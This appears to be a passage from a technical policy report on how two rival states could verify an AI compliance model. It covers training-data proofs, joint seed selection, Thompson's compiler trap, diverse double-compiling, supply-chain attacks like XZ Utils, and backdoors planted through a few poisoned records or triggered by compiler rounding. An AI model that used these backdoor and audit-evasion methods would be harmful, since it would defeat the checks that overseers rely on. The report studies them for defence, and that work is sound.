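Proof of learning, which checks the steps where the weights change most, would catch such a crude swap. But A could spread the change over many steps, and Arun and colleagues report that other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on this method. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool partial reruns as an unsolved problem.

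Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different test, which they call proof of training data. A model does slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on similar examples it hasn't seen. The trainer hands over a series of checkpoints and states which data it used between them, and the checker looks for this effect at each one.

For example, A might claim that the first 100 steps used a particular set of 800 records. If the model's error is clearly lower on those records than on later ones, the claim is plausible. If there is no difference, A probably trained on something else. The test should therefore catch a trainer that replaces much of the declared data or claims to have used records that it left out.

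A few extra records are much harder to catch, because all the declared ones still leave their traces. Donaghy and colleagues raise this objection, since a few bad documents can plant a backdoor. Arun and colleagues also note that the method offers no rigorous guarantee. A further drawback for the verifier is that B needs to see the records to test for them, and once B has them it can simply repeat the run.

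Cryptographic proofs of training would suit the two states best. State A would train on its secret records and produce a short mathematical proof that the agreed program, applied to records with the agreed hashes, gave exactly these weights. State B could check the proof quickly and learn nothing else about the records. But generating such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the training itself, according to Arun and colleagues. Citing work from 2024, they report that proving one training step of a network with 125 million weights takes about 15 minutes.

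At about 15 minutes per step, proving 1,500 steps would take 16 days. The verifier's model is 64 times larger than the one timed, so if the time grows in proportion, the proof would take nearly three years. Faster methods may have appeared since that measurement, but they would have to be about 30 times faster to fit into the month the board allows for testing. Until proofs are that fast, B would probably do better to insist on the jointly guarded machine.

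### Choosing the seed together

Even a perfect match doesn't protect A if B chose the random seed, because B could have tried many seeds and picked one that suited it. If one seed in a hundred produced an adapter that missed a kind of violation B cares about, training 100 versions with different seeds would give B a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such adapter, for about $1,500 at the prices above.

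OPEN-1B's developers derived every random choice from a single published seed, 42. An auditor can confirm that this seed produced the model, but not how many other seeds the developers tried first. There is no particular reason to suspect these developers of trying several, but A would have reason to suspect B of it.

Officials could throw dice for the seed in the same room. If they don't want to travel for every update, they can toss a coin at a distance by committing first and revealing afterwards:

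1. The states fix everything else and exchange its hashes. This covers the records and their labels, the starting weights, the code, the settings and the rule that turns a seed into a data order.
2. A picks a random 256-bit number a and sends B the value Hash("A", a). B picks b and sends Hash("B", b).
3. Once each has the other's hash, both reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
4. The seed is s = a ⊕ b. The symbol means that each bit of s is 1 where the bits of a and b differ and 0 where they are the same. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101.

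If A had simply announced a, B could have picked b to produce any seed it wanted. The hashes prevent this because each state has to fix its number before it learns the other's. If either state chooses at random, all seeds are equally likely, whatever the other does.

Including the state's name in the hash closes a small loophole. Without it, B could send back a copy of A's hash, wait for A to reveal a, and then reveal the same number. The seed would then always be zero, and B could have prepared for that months earlier.

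Step 1 has to come first for a similar reason. If B could still edit its records after learning the seed, it could keep making harmless-looking edits, such as adding a comma, and retraining until the result suited it.

The states should also use the toss to set the data order. They could sort the records by Hash(s, pass, record), where the pass number changes the order each time the program goes through the data. Neither state could then arrange for its own records to come last. For other random choices, Donaghy and colleagues calculate the i-th random number directly from the seed and i, so the number is the same whichever chips are used and however they divide the work.

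The remaining weakness is that one side has to reveal its number first. If A does, B knows the seed before A does and can refuse to reveal its own number, blaming a computer failure. Each repeat of the toss would give B another chance at a seed it likes. A one-minute deadline would leave B almost no time to train and test a version, and the agreement could count a missed deadline as one of B's two proposals for the year. If B still had too many computer failures, the officials could go back to throwing dice in one room, where both sides see the numbers and neither can withhold one.

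## Whether rivals can trust the compilers, frameworks and libraries

Even if A and B choose the seed by coin toss, repeat the training run and get matching hashes, both copies of the verifier may contain the same flaw, because both states used the same toolchain.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers usually write a compiler in the same language as the source code it translates, so they need the old version to build the new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, did it in four steps:

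1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and altered it during translation, so that it also accepted a password he knew.
2. He added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both pieces whenever anyone compiled it.
3. He compiled this version once and installed it as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both pieces from the source code.

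From then on, the source code of the compiler and login program looked clean. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler had to use the installed one, which put both pieces back.

A tainted compiler could do the same to A and B. It might detect the program around the model and make that program output "compliant" whenever a record contains a certain job code. The two states could read every line of source, build the program separately with this compiler and get the same hash without finding the flaw. Thompson noted that he could have hidden his flaw at a lower level, such as in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

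Accounts differ on whether the victims of Ken Thompson's altered compiler noticed it. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that another group at Bell Labs used the compiler and never detected the change. A programmer's notes, *Trusting Trust*, cite a later account in which someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, rebuilt it another way and accidentally removed the backdoor. A government would presumably test its backdoor more carefully. It could also plant several, so that a compiler change that disabled one would leave the others working.

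### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson's attack works because every later compiler descends from the tainted one. Diverse double-compiling checks for this with an unrelated compiler. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof of the method. Wheeler credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who posted it in 1998.

Suppose A wants to know whether a compiler C matches its source code S, and C was built by compiling S with an identical copy of C. A also has a second compiler T, written by different authors.

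1. A compiles S with C and checks that the result is identical to C. If it isn't, A has the wrong settings or tools and must find them first. A tainted compiler also passes this step.
2. A compiles S with T. The result, X, will look quite different from C, because T chooses different instructions, but it should behave exactly as S prescribes.
3. A compiles S again, this time with X.
4. A compares the new result with C, bit for bit.

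If c(S, T) stands for the result of compiling S with T, the test is

c(S, c(S, T)) = C.

If C is clean, C and X are translations of the same source, so they must give the same output when they compile the same thing. If C is tainted, it contains Thompson's extra code, which X lacks as long as T is free of the trap, and the final comparison exposes the difference.

T may be slow and may even contain other malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant exactly the same trap in every compiler that A might pick. A can keep its choice secret or write a simple compiler for the test, and B can do the same with a different compiler. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is used to build much of the world's free software. The method exposed the one of the four that contained a deliberate trap.

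As with any rebuild, someone still has to read the source. The method also requires a precise record of how the compiler was built. Wheeler had trouble recreating the GCC that came with one version of Linux, even with help from its distributor. A and B could avoid this problem by keeping complete records from the start.

The method could also cover compilers for AI chips. T only has to handle the language the chip compiler is written in, usually C++, so A and B would need a second C++ compiler but not a second compiler for the chip. They would also need the chip compiler's source code. AMD publishes most of its compiler's source, while Nvidia keeps important parts of its own secret.

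### Building up from 357 bytes

Another way to avoid inheriting a tainted compiler is to build a new one from a program small enough to check by hand. Guix, a project that distributes a free operating system, does this. Its older method started from ready-made programs totalling about 250 megabytes, which Guix calls next to impossible to audit. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) describes replacing them with a 357-byte program called hex0.

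Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes out the bytes they stand for. An engineer with the processor's manual could check all 357 bytes in a day or so. The rest follows in stages:

1. Hex0 builds more convenient versions of itself, then an assembler, then a compiler for a small part of the C language.
2. That compiler builds Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C, which comes with a better compiler.
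3. Mes and its compiler build TinyCC, a small C compiler.
4. TinyCC leads to an old version of GCC, and that to newer ones.
5. GCC and the tools around it build the other software, more than 22,000 packages in all.

The 2023 chain still relied on some software that nobody had built this way. A 25-megabyte program, about 70,000 times the size of hex0, ran the early steps, and every step ran on an existing Linux kernel. The chain also worked only on PC processors.

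Developers have since shortened the process. In June 2026 they were discussing shpack, which starts from a few hundred bytes and produces a working set of GCC tools. This took just under two minutes on one developer's machine, according to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026). Another developer thought that shpack would still need a running Linux kernel. According to the same logs, an older project, live-bootstrap, can apparently start without one, but only on 32-bit PC processors.

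That limit matters little to A and B, because a compiler running on an old PC can produce programs for a newer processor. They could bootstrap a compiler together in one room, or use the bootstrapped compiler as the T in each other's tests. But the chain gives them only a sound compiler, not a sound AI toolchain, and manufacturers supply parts of that toolchain only as compiled files.

### Tampering with ordinary packages

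Attackers rarely need a method as clever as Thompson's trap. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending its volunteer maintainer useful improvements. Other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan could publish new releases. Two releases, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service.

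Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, before the releases had spread beyond a few mostly experimental versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

The attacker hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source repository. A and B would catch the extra script if they hashed the source when they reviewed it, and they should refuse any test file that an engineer can't read. The attacker also did more than two years of useful work to get the backdoor in place, and a government could easily do the same.

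In December 2024 attackers got into the automated system that publishes Ultralytics, a popular machine-learning package for recognising objects in images, and released versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The package users downloaded differed from the code developers had reviewed.

A file of weights can hide code that runs when the file is loaded. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, has a loading mode that is supposed to prevent this, but in April 2025 its developers disclosed that a specially made file could still run code in that mode. A and B could instead store the weights as a plain list of numbers of fixed length, which a very short program can read.

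An unmodified compiler can also activate a flaw planted in a model. Deep-learning compilers rearrange a model's calculations to make them faster, which changes the rounding, and B could design weights so that one of those small changes activates a backdoor. A would find nothing wrong when testing the uncompiled model, but the compiled version in the facility would behave differently when the trigger appeared in its input. In 2025, researchers built models that behaved normally until an unmodified commercial compiler processed them. A and B should therefore test the compiled version and include its hash in the baseline, or avoid using such a compiler.

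### Which layers the verifier can do without

Companies run language models on many layers of software to serve many users quickly. The verifier processes one record at a time and outputs one of two words, so it needs much less software.

The verifier may not need AI chips. A model with eight billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token it reads. Counting each such pair as one step, a record of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 trillion steps. If a plain program manages 2 billion steps a second on one core of an ordinary processor, it would take a little over an hour per record. If each state filed 1,000 records a month, four cores would be enough for both. A server with 64 cores could handle a model ten times the size, but a vote of fifty adapters on the eight-billion-weight model would need about three servers. The 1970s processor in Kütt and Glaser's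 barrier, at 2,000 cycles a step, would take some 500 years per record.

Each state could even repeat the training of an adapter this way. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as reading, so training on 12 million tokens would take one 64-core server about 26 days, or five servers less than a week.

| Layer | Its usual job | What A and B could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Groups requests from many users | Cut it |
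| Framework | Builds and trains almost any model | Replace it with a program for one model |
| Numerical library | Multiplies matrices quickly | Use simple loops that add in a fixed order |
| Driver and firmware | Control the AI chip | Cut them along with the chip |
| Operating system | Shares the machine among programs | Replace it with a small verified one |
| Processor | Runs everything else | Use one from each state and compare results |

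Replacing the framework is a fairly modest task. Programmers have run a small language model with a complete program of under 1,000 lines of C, and trained one with not much more. A and B would each write their own version from a shared document that specifies every calculation, its order and its rounding.

If the two versions then produce the same weights, the match is stronger evidence than a match between two copies of PyTorch, because a flaw in A's tools would not normally appear in B's. Rhyner and colleagues achieved part of this by producing identical weights on AMD and Nvidia chips. But both companies are American, and the same Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of their AI chips.

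Independently written versions of a program protect better against sabotage than against honest mistakes. In an experiment that Wheeler discusses, programmers who worked separately from one specification made errors on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, probably because everyone found the same parts difficult. Two teams could both misread an ambiguous rounding rule, but they are very unlikely to plant the same backdoor by coincidence.

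### What formal verification covers

Formal verification proves, in steps that a computer can check, that a program does what its specification says on every input, whereas tests try only some inputs. The best-known evidence that this works for real systems comes from HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Davidad says that between 2013 and 2017 it showed that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. In one test, professional hackers who started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's software could not break into the rest.

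The programme used seL4, a very small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took roughly 20 person-years. If effort grew in proportion to length, proving a 1,000-line program for running the verifier's model would take a little over two person-years, which two governments could easily staff. A million-line driver would take about 2,300.

This is roughly where verification stops for AI chips. Davidad lists adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them as remaining work, and he expects AI to make such proofs take much less work. A and B would not have to trust an AI system that wrote a proof, because a small program can check each step and each state could write its own checker. People would still have to read the specification and agree that it matches what they intended.

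Proofs can cover compilers as well. Wheeler describes CompCert, a compiler with a proof that, for a large part of the C language, the code it produces for one type of processor matches the original program. But the proof covers only the compiler's source code. Thompson's trap could still enter when someone turns that source code into a working program, so the states would want to combine the proof with a second compiler or a bootstrap.

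No proof about the software can show that the model judges records correctly, because nobody can write a specification for that. The proofs also assume that the processor works as described, and it may not. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program can flip bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, even if the software has no bugs. Davidad is less confident about protecting hardware from physical and electromagnetic attack than about securing the code.

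### Chips that neither side trusts

Advocates of AI verification sometimes say that in decades of arms control, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip that both could trust, and the record broadly supports this. None of the information barriers that Kütt and Glaser reviewed had satisfied both sides, and the AVNG's demonstration in Sarov does not show that either government would have relied on its chips to count real warheads.

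The two countries achieved a lot without such a chip, which the claim omits. They let each other examine radiation detectors, exchanged telemetry playback equipment and settled a dispute over an X-ray scanner. They evaluated each device as a whole, each had a narrow function, and there was often another way to check the result. A processor running a language model is harder to accept on that basis.

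Wheeler considered applying his method to chips and found it possible only in theory. Files can be compared exactly, but untampered chips of the same design differ in small defects. Manufacturers also keep details of the finished layout secret, sometimes even from the designers. Finding one chip clean doesn't show that the next one off the line is clean. Researchers have shown that an attacker can tamper with a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which ordinary optical inspection would not detect.

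A and B could avoid the problem by each bringing a computer that it trusts. One proposed design for checking data centres connects the two sides only by light. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, sends a copy of the incoming data to each side's machine. For the verifier, it would work like this:

1. The splitter delivers each record to A's machine and B's machine.
2. Both run the same weights with the same agreed arithmetic, and each arrives at a verdict.
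3. Each sends its verdict to the other by light.
4. The facility releases the verdict only if the two agree.

A relies on its own machine, so it no longer has to authenticate one that B might have altered. Step 4 also helps with certification, because the agreed arithmetic allows only one correct verdict for each record, and B's machine has already computed it. If A's machine changed its answers to leak a secret, they would not match B's.

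A's machine might still leak information through radio signals, its power use or the timing of its answers, so the facility would need shielding, a separate power supply and fixed times for releasing answers. Once the machine has read B's records, B won't let A take it back, so the two states would have to destroy both machines together at the end of their service. Both machines would also share any blind spot in the weights.

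When the verdicts differ, the states can trace the disagreement to a single operation, as they would for two training runs. That should show whose machine was wrong, but not whether the error was accidental or deliberate. B could stop the verifier at will by making its machine give wrong answers, so the agreement should count days lost to its machine's errors against the number of days B may halt the verifier each year.
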